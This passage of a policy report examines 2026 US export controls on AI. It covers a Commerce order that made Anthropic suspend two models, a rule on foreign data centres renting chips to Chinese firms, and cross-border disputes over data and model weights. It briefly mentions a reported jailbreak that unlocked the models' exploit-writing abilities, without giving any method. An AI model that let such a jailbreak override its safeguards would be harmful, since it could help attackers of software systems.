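The American rule was also less strict about location. The Reserve Bank made Mastercard delete its foreign copies, but the Bureau let an American company keep weights in dozens of countries if it ran the sites securely. Developers therefore did not have to serve every customer from one country. However, the Bureau had to treat a company's nationality as a sign of how safely it would handle the weights, and an American company can have poor security or a disloyal employee.

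The Reserve Bank relied on its power to authorise payment companies, whereas the Bureau could put pressure on foreign data centres because they needed American chips. Unlike an ordinary bank regulator, the Bureau could therefore influence companies that had no American customers. This influence would shrink as Chinese chips improved, and it was weaker over companies that already had all the chips they needed.

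An Indian regulator would have gained little from the American system even if a copy of the weights had been stored in Mumbai. The American rule gave the regulator no right to inspect the site or see the yearly security certificate. If the regulator had ordered the cloud company to hand over the weights, the company would have needed an American licence to obey.

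## US orders of 2026 on access to models and data centres

The January 2025 rule set out in advance which model weights companies could send to which countries. After shelving it, the Trump administration took narrower steps. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic, which could not establish who its customers were, to switch off its two most advanced models. In November the department issued a rule on foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Both measures required companies to know who their customers were, as banks have had to for decades, but neither fixed where a company must keep its weights.

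### The letter to Anthropic

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign person in any country, including foreign staff at Anthropic's American offices, could access Fable 5 or the more powerful Mythos 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's announcement, which said that the company had to disable both models for all customers and that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

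Most US export controls apply to everyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security publishes a list of controlled items and the countries to which exporting them requires a licence. The Bureau can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for particular exports, even if the published rules would allow them. The Bureau does not have to consult the public first, and the company has to comply at once. Nvidia received such a letter in 2022 about selling its AI chips to China.

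The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites public reports that another American company had warned senior officials about it. Researchers had reportedly found a method that let users reach the models' full hacking abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, describes the affair as a disagreement over a perceived flaw, so the seriousness of the jailbreak was in dispute.

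If the reports were accurate, the danger justified quick action. But nationality was a poor way to decide who should lose access, because an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak and a foreign spy could have opened an account through an American front company. The department probably chose export law because it was the fastest tool available. In practice, the letter had the effect of a product recall.

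### What was new in law

The department gave two legal grounds for the letter, which Mayer Brown sets out:

- The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- The export regulations let the Bureau require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

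Mayer Brown doubts that these grounds support controls as broad as the letter's. The January 2025 rule controlled model weights, whereas the letter seemed to control the model itself. US law defines controlled technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and the letter did not identify one. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996, so the word was not chosen with today's AI models in mind.

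The letter also treated the use of a model over a network as an export. The Bureau had taken the opposite position in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in June. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, explains that under the older reading a company can let foreigners run software on an American server without exporting it, as long as they cannot download the software and do not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. By that test, letting a lawyer in Toronto ask Fable 5 a question would not require an export licence.

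A bill called the Remote Access Security Act would give the Bureau power over remote access, which suggests that members of Congress did not think it already had that power. The House has passed the bill, but it was not yet law when the department sent the letter.

Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the claim about foreign intelligence services, because the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for it. But that legal ground covers only named countries, and the letter required the same licence for all foreigners, whatever their nationality or occupation. The firm knows of no precedent for this.

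The government's case was probably strongest for Anthropic's foreign engineers, some of whom may work directly with the weights. Much older rules on foreign employees could already cover that work. The case was weakest for ordinary customers, who were the great majority of those affected.

If the Bureau keeps to the letter's reasoning, many other companies could need licences. Mayer Brown gives the example of a cloud company whose security software finds weaknesses in its customers' systems. On a broad reading, each foreign customer's use of the software could count as an export, and so could each foreign engineer's maintenance of it. The firm suggests a more predictable approach, in which the Bureau would publish a control with technical thresholds in a category it keeps for new technologies.

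### Eighteen days

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic said the government had approved the model for a set of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The letter kept the requirement for Fable 5, so that model, which was less dangerous and intended for general use, remained unavailable for longer than Mythos 5.

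On 30 June Lutnick wrote to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic confirmed the same day that the department had lifted the controls in a post quoted by Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The company began restoring access on 1 July. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers could use Fable 5 that day through Anthropic's own platforms, including its API and its coding tool, Claude Code.

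Before sales resumed, Anthropic agreed to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse and to cooperate more closely with the government, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the result as a "fragile truce". The letter was therefore effective as pressure, whatever its legal merits. It stopped Anthropic from selling two flagship models for almost three weeks, and the company made concessions to end the restriction.

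No court had ruled on the order by the time the department withdrew it. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had sued in *Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*. It asked the court to cancel and block the letter, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. American courts normally dismiss a challenge to an order that the government has withdrawn, although they can continue if the government could easily do the same thing again. The withdrawal left open whether the department may treat remote use as an export, and made a court ruling on that question less likely.

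### The voluntary review

On 2 June, ten days before the first letter, the White House published an executive order on advanced AI and security. It invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the review lasts 30 days and focuses on cyber risks, and that officials had until 1 August to work out the details. The order states that it does not create a licensing system. RUSI adds that the government sees a model before any of the developer's trusted partners, and that a classified threshold determines which models qualify.

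It is unclear how voluntary this is. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, a second developer announced that it had shown its new models to the government and would release them first to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with officials. The developer called this a "short-term step" that the government had requested. Graylin and Rosenwasser appear to describe the same episode, but they write that the administration had extended its restrictions to OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

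RUSI contrasts the order with the EU's AI Act, a published law that gives European officials the power to request documents, test models and appoint outside experts. Developers can read the Act to find out whether it applies to them. Nobody outside the government can check the US order's classified threshold, and without a common standard each company has to negotiate alone. RUSI points out that Anthropic was in a weak position to refuse because the government had already designated it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute with the Defense Department over surveillance and autonomous weapons.

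Secrecy has some justification, because a published threshold for dangerous hacking abilities might help an adversary work out what American agencies fear most. Bank supervisors also keep many of their findings about individual banks confidential, but the banks know which rules they have to meet.

### Objections from users abroad

RUSI mainly objects, as the French president did, that Washington can cut off allied users overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order also damaged trust in American AI and sent customers to Chinese competitors. The day after the shutdown, the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as free of borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published an open model built on one from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese developer Sakana promoted a model as free of export control risk. Even Palantir, an American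 defence contractor, recommended open weights to customers who wanted to control their own AI.

The timing is weaker evidence than Graylin and Rosenwasser suggest. Z.ai could not have trained a frontier model overnight, so the shutdown may have affected its advertising and release date but not its decision to build the model. They also note that Chinese open models rose from under 2% of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many different models, in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among its top models in 2026. Much of that rise must have come before June. It shows that customers had alternatives, which made the order more costly for American companies, but not that the order caused customers to leave.

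Graylin and Rosenwasser are right that the order was awkward for the developer's own research. They conclude that a ban on foreign nationals would lock out most engineers at leading American laboratories, where up to 70% of technical staff are foreign-born. Many foreign-born engineers are American citizens, however, so the ban would lock out a smaller share.

Open models also limit what such an order can achieve. RUSI reports that some of them were approaching the frontier on tests of hacking ability, although closed models kept an advantage in the hardest kinds of exploitation. So in June the government still had a lead to protect, but that lead was shrinking.

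### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to comply selectively with an order that took effect immediately, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. The order covered foreigners in the United States as well as abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Checking passports would also have misclassified some users, because American export law generally treats permanent residents like citizens.

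The problem is worse when companies buy access for other people. A law firm may have one account for staff of a dozen nationalities, and a software company may build Claude into a product whose users Anthropic never deals with. Anthropic would have had to require every such customer to check its own users, then trust the results. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need such controls.

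A developer that cannot tell foreign users from domestic ones can obey an order barring foreign users only by switching the model off. Developers would therefore need a way to check nationality before any such rule took effect. They would probably have to ask ordinary users for identity documents, which would deter some of them and create a large store of personal data for thieves to target.

Under the exemptions of 26 June, the department approved organisations, including their foreign employees, so Anthropic needed a list of partners instead of every user's nationality. The November rule also focuses on organisations.

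### The rule on foreign data centres

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, which an agency can bring into force before the public has commented. Comments are open until 19 January 2027. The Bureau said in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout, which a presidential order has substituted for "artificial intelligence".

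For years, a Chinese company that could not buy advanced American chips could rent them in another country. The advisory opinions that protected foreign chatbot users also protected this trade, because renting out computing power was not an export. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if the sender knows that the data centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places.

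The rule also covers changes of use. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts serving a Chinese customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if somebody else imported the chips. A company that provided such a service before the rule came out has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, or it may face restrictions on future chips. The Bureau will decide applications case by case.

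Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how the threshold works. It is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure behind the January 2025 caps. In H100 chips, that is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

An operator cannot fall below the threshold by spreading work across several sites that share resources, because the rule counts linked data centres together, whether the links are physical or digital.

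The significance of 760 chips depends on the purpose. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, training a model at the 10²⁶ operations that the January 2025 rule used as its threshold would take:

10²⁶ ÷ (760 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years

Few companies would wait that long for a model that rivals could overtake in months. Running a model takes much less computing power than training one, and 760 chips could hold 21 copies of a 2.8-terabyte model. A Chinese company below the threshold could serve many users with a stolen American model without its data centre provider needing a licence. The rule therefore restricts training much more effectively than it restricts the use of stolen weights.

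The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. ByteDance could presumably keep renting chips in Malaysia to run TikTok's recommendations there, but the data centre's operator would need a licence for ByteDance to train a large chatbot on the same chips. The operator may have trouble telling the two uses apart, because it can see how many chips a customer uses but may be able to see what the customer runs on them only if the customer allows it.

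The Bureau avoided the weakest part of the June letter by attaching the duty to chips. Because the chips themselves cross a border or change use, it did not have to argue that a person who uses a computer from abroad has received an export. Wiley concludes that the rule substantially narrows the older opinions but does not overturn them. The Bureau would hardly have needed such an indirect method if remote use were already an export, as the June letter assumed.

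The rule also ended the January 2025 controls on weights, so the "is informed" letter became the government's most obvious way to restrict a particular model.

### Megaspeed and the five countries

The rule came out days after Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder, resigned as its chief executive amid scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company. Megaspeed is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, according to WDBO's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). It also rents computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, including some in Malaysia. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) says the former head reportedly helped arrange $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and that some of those chips may have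 gone to China.

Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was already illegal, but renting them out from Malaysia was generally lawful under the advisory opinions. Morrison Foerster notes, however, that the new rule contains contestable statements about the legal status of past arrangements. Customer checks would have helped with the rentals but would not have stopped anyone from smuggling servers.

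To prevent physical diversion, the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau of Industry and Security considers unusually risky. Companies based in the United States, or with an American parent, are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add countries to the list after consulting other officials. The Bureau also threatens governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter limits on chips, and it can blacklist the companies involved.

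John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). He said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is accurate for the newest chips, but in 2026 the government allowed limited sales of somewhat older ones to China.

### What banks check and what data centres check

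The January 2026 rule on some of those chip sales made it a condition that the company receiving the chips apply "rigorous Know Your Customer (KYC) procedures" to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). The term comes from banking, where it means finding out who a customer really is before doing business with them. American banks have to collect and check a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. Since 2018 they have also had to find out who owns a large part of a company that opens an account, because criminals often hide behind companies.

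| | American bank | Data centre under the November rule | Anthropic under the June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to check | Each new customer and a company's main owners | Companies that rent computing power, and their owners | Every individual user |
| What to find out | Identity | Headquarters, ownership and control | Whether the user is a foreign person |
| Minimum size | None for an ordinary account | 760 H100s or the equivalent | None |
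| Time allowed | Before or soon after the account opens | 90 days for existing services | None |

Checking customers is easier for a data centre operator than for a bank in one respect. A bank may have millions of customers, whereas only a few companies in any country rent hundreds of advanced chips at once. The operator can therefore spend days on each of them, reading company registers and asking who will pay the bills. It also has plenty of warning, because a customer can't conceal that it wants 760 chips.

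Front companies are a problem for both. A Chinese developer could set up a firm in Singapore, put a local resident in charge and rent through a reseller. The rule covers indirect access and indirect ownership, and "knowledge" in export law includes deliberately ignoring obvious signs, so an operator can't protect itself by asking no questions. But banks have searched for hidden owners for many years, and criminals still get past them. An operator that earns most of its income from one large customer may not search hard.

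The bigger gap is in supervision. Government examiners regularly visit banks to test their customer checks, and banks must report suspicious transactions without being asked. The Bureau has no comparable team in every country with a large data centre. It relies mainly on operators' fear of losing access to American chips, which is a strong incentive while those chips are the best available but weaker for a company that already has all it needs.

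The same checks could be useful for weights. Before placing a copy of its weights in a foreign data centre, a developer could find out who owns the operator and who else rents space there. The November rule does not require this, since it covers the customers who use the chips and not the models stored in the data centre. But an operator that had already traced its customers' owners could answer most of the developer's questions.

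### A tax on data centres abroad

On 20 November, a day after the rule took effect, President Trump said American technology companies would face "a tremendous tax" if they built AI data centres in other countries. He gave no details and said he had not yet told his officials, according to *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (ABC News, 2026). *Trump floats major tax on U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas* (Bragg, 2026) reports that he also spoke of blocking such projects altogether. His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them".

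Only Congress can impose a federal tax, and Trump did not say whether he would ask Congress for one or try to use powers he already had. Any bill would probably need support from the Democrats, who had just won control of Congress. Bragg reports that voters chose to limit data centre development in 52 of 53 local and state ballot measures in 2026, so a tax that pushed more data centres into the United States could meet local resistance.

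Companies build data centres abroad to respond faster to nearby customers, to have a backup if another site fails, and to comply with some countries' laws requiring local data processing. If the tax had no exceptions, an American company could owe it for complying with the Reserve Bank of India's data rules.

The proposal also conflicts with the rule of 16 November. The rule made it easier for American companies than for others to send chips to Malaysia and Brazil, on the reasonable assumption that the Bureau can supervise American companies more easily. A tax on their data centres would penalise the operators that the rule favours.

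The tax could have the opposite effect on weights from the one the government wants. A developer that needed a copy in Mumbai could avoid the tax by renting space from an Indian-owned data centre instead of an American one. The January 2025 rule would normally have stopped the developer from placing the most advanced weights there, but the Bureau removed that control the day before Trump spoke.

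## When two states claim the same server

Anthropic switched off two models in June 2026 because its own government ordered it to, and it would have had to obey even if every copy of the weights had been in Frankfurt. German police could have entered the building, but no German authority could have cancelled the American order. Police and bank supervisors have argued for more than forty years over records held in another country, often because one state had authority over the company and another over the place where it kept the records.

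### Territory, operator and chips

A jurisdictional hook is a legal basis for a state's claim over a facility. A data centre can have several hooks at once. Suppose an American cloud company runs one in Frankfurt on Nvidia chips:

| Basis of the claim | Who can use it | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | Germany and the EU | Entering the building, seizing machines, fining the local subsidiary | The staff and passwords that control the machines may be abroad |
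| The operator's nationality | The United States | Ordering the head office to copy, delete or switch off | The host state may punish the company for obeying |
| Control over the chips | The United States | Refusing further chips and attaching conditions to their use | It gives officials no way into a machine that is already running |

The first two claims are well established in international law. A state may regulate what happens on its territory, and it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. The claim over chips is newer and rests on American export rules, which still apply to certain products after they are sold. How much control a legal claim gives a state depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and any treaties between the states.

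Even a spare copy can give the state where it is stored a legal claim to the data. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, used to keep every message in both the Netherlands and Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get messages from the Virginia centre, including some about payments between Europeans. Newspapers revealed this in 2006. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland and stopped copying messages between Europeans to the United States. In 2010 the EU and the United States agreed that the Treasury could still request the data, with Europol, the EU's police agency, checking each request.

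A mirror rule for weights would likewise give each country that demanded a local copy a legal hold over the model.

### Who operates the world's data centres

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, tried to measure how often a data centre operator's nationality differs from the country where the data centre is located. They looked for data centre projects in 193 countries, excluding the United States, and found 775 in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion. They used an AI search tool to find reports and checked every entry by hand. The list ends in the third quarter of 2024 and includes both planned and finished projects.

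For each project they recorded who ran the site or provided its cloud services. They also weighted projects by investment, as a rough measure of computing power:

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese, including sites in China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic (other than Chinese) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
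| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies operated relatively few of the projects but much of the expensive computing power, accounting for about 75% of the investment whose operator is known. Outside China, Chinese companies operated 6% of the projects and accounted for 1% of the investment. Every AI project that disclosed its main chips used American designs, including those with no American operator.

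Richardson and colleagues conclude that a country does not secure control over its computing by building data centres at home if foreign companies run them. They also estimate how much of the world's computing power the United States could claim. About 54% is on American soil, according to the Synergy Research Group, and American companies run 48% of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76, or 76%

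This number is much less certain than the conclusion about sovereignty. Synergy counted only very large "hyperscale" data centres, whereas the 775 projects include small government ones. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, so the American share of the total could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The search also targeted "sovereign" projects, which probably favoured those that governments advertise. Chinese projects are underreported.

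The word "operator" also covers companies with very different degrees of control over the servers. Amazon owns the servers it rents out and its engineers maintain them, but Equinix, another American company on the list, largely rents space to customers who bring their own machines. An American order could make Equinix cut off a customer's power, but would be much less useful for getting a copy of a file.

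The broad finding fits other evidence. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a finding by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that about 70% of national AI projects had a foreign partner and that four-fifths of those partners were American. Many countries have no local AI cloud to claim authority over. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that a study of the main cloud providers found AI chips in only 132 of their 225 regional clusters and 33 countries.

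### The emails in Dublin

In December 2013 a federal judge in New York issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's emails as part of a drug trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account details it held in the United States but refused to hand over the emails, which were in Dublin because it stored each account near the country the customer named when signing up.

The Justice Department argued that no search in Ireland was needed, because Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from the United States. It relied on a rule from bank investigations. In the early 1980s a federal court in Florida fined the Bank of Nova Scotia $1.825 million for its delay in producing records from Caribbean branches, where secrecy laws restricted their release. The court focused on whether the bank controlled the records and gave little weight to where they were.

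Microsoft replied that a warrant authorises a search of a place and that a New York judge could not authorise a search in Dublin. American investigators could have asked Ireland for help under a treaty, and the Irish government told the court it would consider such a request quickly.

An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in July 2016. It held that the 1986 law behind the warrant protected users' privacy, that the intrusion would take place in Dublin, and that Congress had never indicated that the law applied abroad. But the ruling made the reach of American police depend on where a company stored its data and whether a customer had told the truth about where he lived. Google split files and moved the pieces between countries automatically, so investigators might have had no particular government to ask for help. Several other American judges declined to follow the ruling.

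The Supreme Court heard the Microsoft case in February 2018. Congress changed the law a month later, before the Court had ruled. The Court then dismissed the case because the government had obtained a new warrant.

### The CLOUD Act

The new law, the Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act, adopted the Justice Department's position that a cloud or communications provider subject to American jurisdiction must hand over data it possesses or controls, even if the data is abroad. Investigators still need a warrant to read the contents of a customer's files, which requires showing a judge that the files probably contain evidence of a crime.

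The Act also allows a country that meets certain standards on rights to sign an agreement that lets its police send requests directly to American providers, without going through the slow treaty process. In return, American police can do the same with that country's providers. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. The EU began negotiating one in 2019.

An agreement also lets a provider ask the American court to cancel an order if the customer is a foreigner living abroad and obeying would break the partner country's law. If the data is in a country with no agreement, the provider has to rely on a vaguer doctrine, under which a judge weighs the foreign law against American interests.

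In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the head of legal affairs at Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that it had never happened.

### Schrems II and European data

Europeans also worried about American intelligence agencies, which work under different laws from the police. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets these agencies require American providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate warrant for each target. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a renewal in March 2026 allows this collection until March 2027, while Congress considers whether to extend the law.

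Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, complained to Ireland's regulator that Facebook was sending his data within these agencies' reach. The EU's highest court ruled in his favour twice. In 2015 it struck down Safe Harbour, which had let companies send personal data to the United States freely. In July 2020, in *Schrems II*, it struck down the replacement, Privacy Shield, finding that American surveillance went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no independent court in which to challenge it.

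The court still let companies transfer data under standard contracts approved by the European Commission, but they had to check whether the law at the destination would prevent the recipient from honouring the contract, and stop sending the data if it would. The Irish regulator applied the same test to data access by TikTok's engineers in China.

The European Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023, after President Biden issued an order that limited surveillance and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis* (Wery, 2025) describes how the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision. Philippe Latombe, the French member of parliament who brought that case, has appealed to the higher court that decided *Schrems II*.

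On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court cast new doubt on the framework by ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could dismiss without cause a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces companies' privacy promises. EU law requires independent oversight of personal data. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, argued in *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* that the framework had therefore collapsed, since the European Commission's decision approving it refers to the FTC 259 times. The EU's data protection board asked the European Commission to review the framework.

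EU and US officials disagree with noyb. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission, who said the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the framework and not government access to data. This is a fair reading of the ruling, but noyb's other objection does concern government access. It points out that the Data Protection Review Court is part of the executive branch and that its independence depends on a presidential order, which President Trump could change. As of November 2026, the framework remained in force with more than 3,700 participating organisations, and Schrems was preparing to file another challenge.

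### How a company ends up breaking one law or the other

These rulings concern personal data, and weights usually don't count as personal data. The European Data Protection Board concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so some weights might count as personal data if people's details can be extracted from them. Since September 2025, the EU's Data Act has also restricted foreign governments' access to non-personal data held by cloud providers in the EU.

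Suppose a French developer keeps the secret weights of a model on an American cloud company's servers in Frankfurt, and American prosecutors suspect that the developer built the model with stolen trade secrets. The conflict could unfold like this:

1. The prosecutors persuade an American judge that the weights are probably evidence of a crime, and the judge issues a warrant.
2. They serve it on the cloud company's head office in the United States. They do not need Germany's permission.
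3. The company's engineers can copy the file from Frankfurt, so the company controls it and the CLOUD Act applies.
4. The Data Act requires the company to prevent the disclosure if it would conflict with European law, for example the protection of trade secrets. Without a treaty that covers the request, the company may comply only if the order is specific and gives its reasons, and if the American court can consider objections and European legal interests.
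5. The company asks the American court to cancel or narrow the order. The judge considers how important the evidence is, whether Germany could supply it through a treaty, and what penalty the company faces in Europe.
6. If the judge insists, the company must either hand over the weights and risk a European penalty or refuse and risk punishment for contempt of court.

The outcome usually depends on which state can hurt the company more. In 2019 an American court held three Chinese banks in contempt and fined each $50,000 a day for withholding records in an investigation into North Korean money laundering, although the banks said Chinese law forbade them to comply. The banks had some presence in the United States, but they had strong reasons to fear the Chinese government. An American cloud company has its head office, its executives and much of its revenue in the United States, so it would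 probably obey the American order.

A developer that encrypts the stored weights and keeps the key has some protection, because the cloud company can hand over only unreadable data and the CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt it. But the weights normally have to be readable in memory while the model runs. The European Data Protection Board faced the same problem with personal data in 2021, when it could not think of an effective technical safeguard for cases where a cloud provider needs unencrypted data to do its work.

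### An American developer's weights in Frankfurt

The case is simpler, and worse for the host state, if the weights belong to an American developer. European trade secret law protects the developer's right to its own file and gives Germany no reason to stop the company from copying it back to the United States or deleting it. Washington would not need the CLOUD Act, because an order to stop serving the model would be enough. The June order ended access on every platform. Woodward and Rogoyski note that customers who used the two models through large cloud companies lost access as well, because the duty to comply lay with Anthropic.

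A host state could try to use emergency powers to keep the servers running. The Dutch government tried something comparable in September 2025, when it used a 1952 law to block decisions by the Chinese owner of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker. China then restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which threatened car production in Europe, and the Dutch government suspended its order in November. German officials who took over a data centre would face similar retaliation from the United States, and they might find only an encrypted file if the developer held the key in California.

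Conflicts can also start in Europe. If a developer refuses the European Commission access to a frontier model under the AI Act, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's evaluators are foreign persons under American law. If the US government issued another letter like the one in June, the developer would need an American licence to give them access.

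### Access first in financial trade agreements

Financial regulators have settled part of this conflict by agreeing in advance on what each needs. They learned why this mattered from the collapse of the American investment bank Lehman Brothers in September 2008. Lehman had nearly 3,000 legal entities in about 50 countries, many of which shared computer systems. When it failed, officials in each country took control of the local companies, and some struggled to get records held by another part of the group.

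American financial regulators concluded that they might sometimes need to insist on local data storage. That conclusion shaped the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that the United States and 11 other countries signed in February 2016. The agreement barred members from requiring companies to use local servers as a condition of doing business, but it excluded financial firms from this protection. American banks objected that other governments could force them to build data centres abroad. The United States withdrew in 2017, and the remaining members kept the exclusion.

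The US Treasury had meanwhile looked for a compromise, which became article 17.18 of the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), in force since July 2020. It works as follows:

- A member may not require a financial firm to keep its computers on the member's territory as long as the member's regulators have "immediate, direct, complete, and ongoing access" to the firm's data abroad.
- If the regulators lack this access, the member must give the firm a reasonable chance to fix the problem, as far as practicable.
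- If the firm does not fix it, the member may require local storage.

A 2019 trade agreement between the United States and Japan took the same approach. India's payment rule would fail this test unless the Reserve Bank could show that it had been unable to read records held abroad and had given the companies time to fix the problem.

On 1 July 2026 the United States declined to extend the North American agreement to 2042, so it will expire in 2036 unless the three countries agree otherwise, and they will review it every year until then (CBS News' *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico* (2026)). Percival's *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (2026) reports that Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney met Trump on 18 November and described the talks as "two steps forward, one step back". In early December the US trade representative suggested that the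 three countries might reach an interim deal at the coming G20 summit, according to EconoTimes' *Greer Says Interim U.S.-Canada-Mexico Trade Deal Could Be Reached at G20* (2026). The public argument has been mainly about tariffs and trade deficits, but the data clause would lapse with the rest of the agreement.

Article 17.18 would suit the supervision of AI developers quite well. A Canadian regulator could read an American developer's test results and access logs without requiring a local copy of the weights, and the threat of forced local storage would give the developer a reason to cooperate. The article would not, however, keep models available during a shutdown. When Anthropic's models stopped working in June, a Canadian regulator with full access to the company's records would have learned why, but Canadian customers still could not have used the models.

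### Data embassies

A host state can also agree not to enforce its territorial claim. Estonia, which runs most public services online and fears a Russian attack, signed an agreement with Luxembourg in 2017 to keep copies of important state records, such as its land and population registers, in a data centre there. Luxembourg treats the room much like an embassy, so Luxembourg's police may not enter without Estonia's consent, and Estonian law governs the data. The two countries needed a new treaty because the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations does not mention servers. Monaco later made a similar arrangement with Luxembourg.

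Some countries have offered more commercial versions. Under a 2018 law in Bahrain, foreign customers' data in the country's data centres can remain subject to the law of the customers' home country. In April 2025 Saudi Arabia published a draft law that would let foreign states run data centres on Saudi soil under their own law, or companies do so under an agreement between the two governments.

An American developer could find such an arrangement attractive for weights hosted in the Gulf, because local courts could not order anyone to hand over a copy and local police could not lawfully seize the servers. But the agreement would bind only the government that signed it and would do little to stop a spy on the staff. The host would also give up the inspections that a bank supervisor would expect, and it would still lose the model if the US government ordered the developer to withdraw it.

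Estonia's data embassy approach would help a smaller country more if that country held the weights. It could store its own national model, or an open model it had downloaded, in a friendly state as insurance against invasion. It could not store a closed American model this way, because it would have no copy.

### What allies want after June

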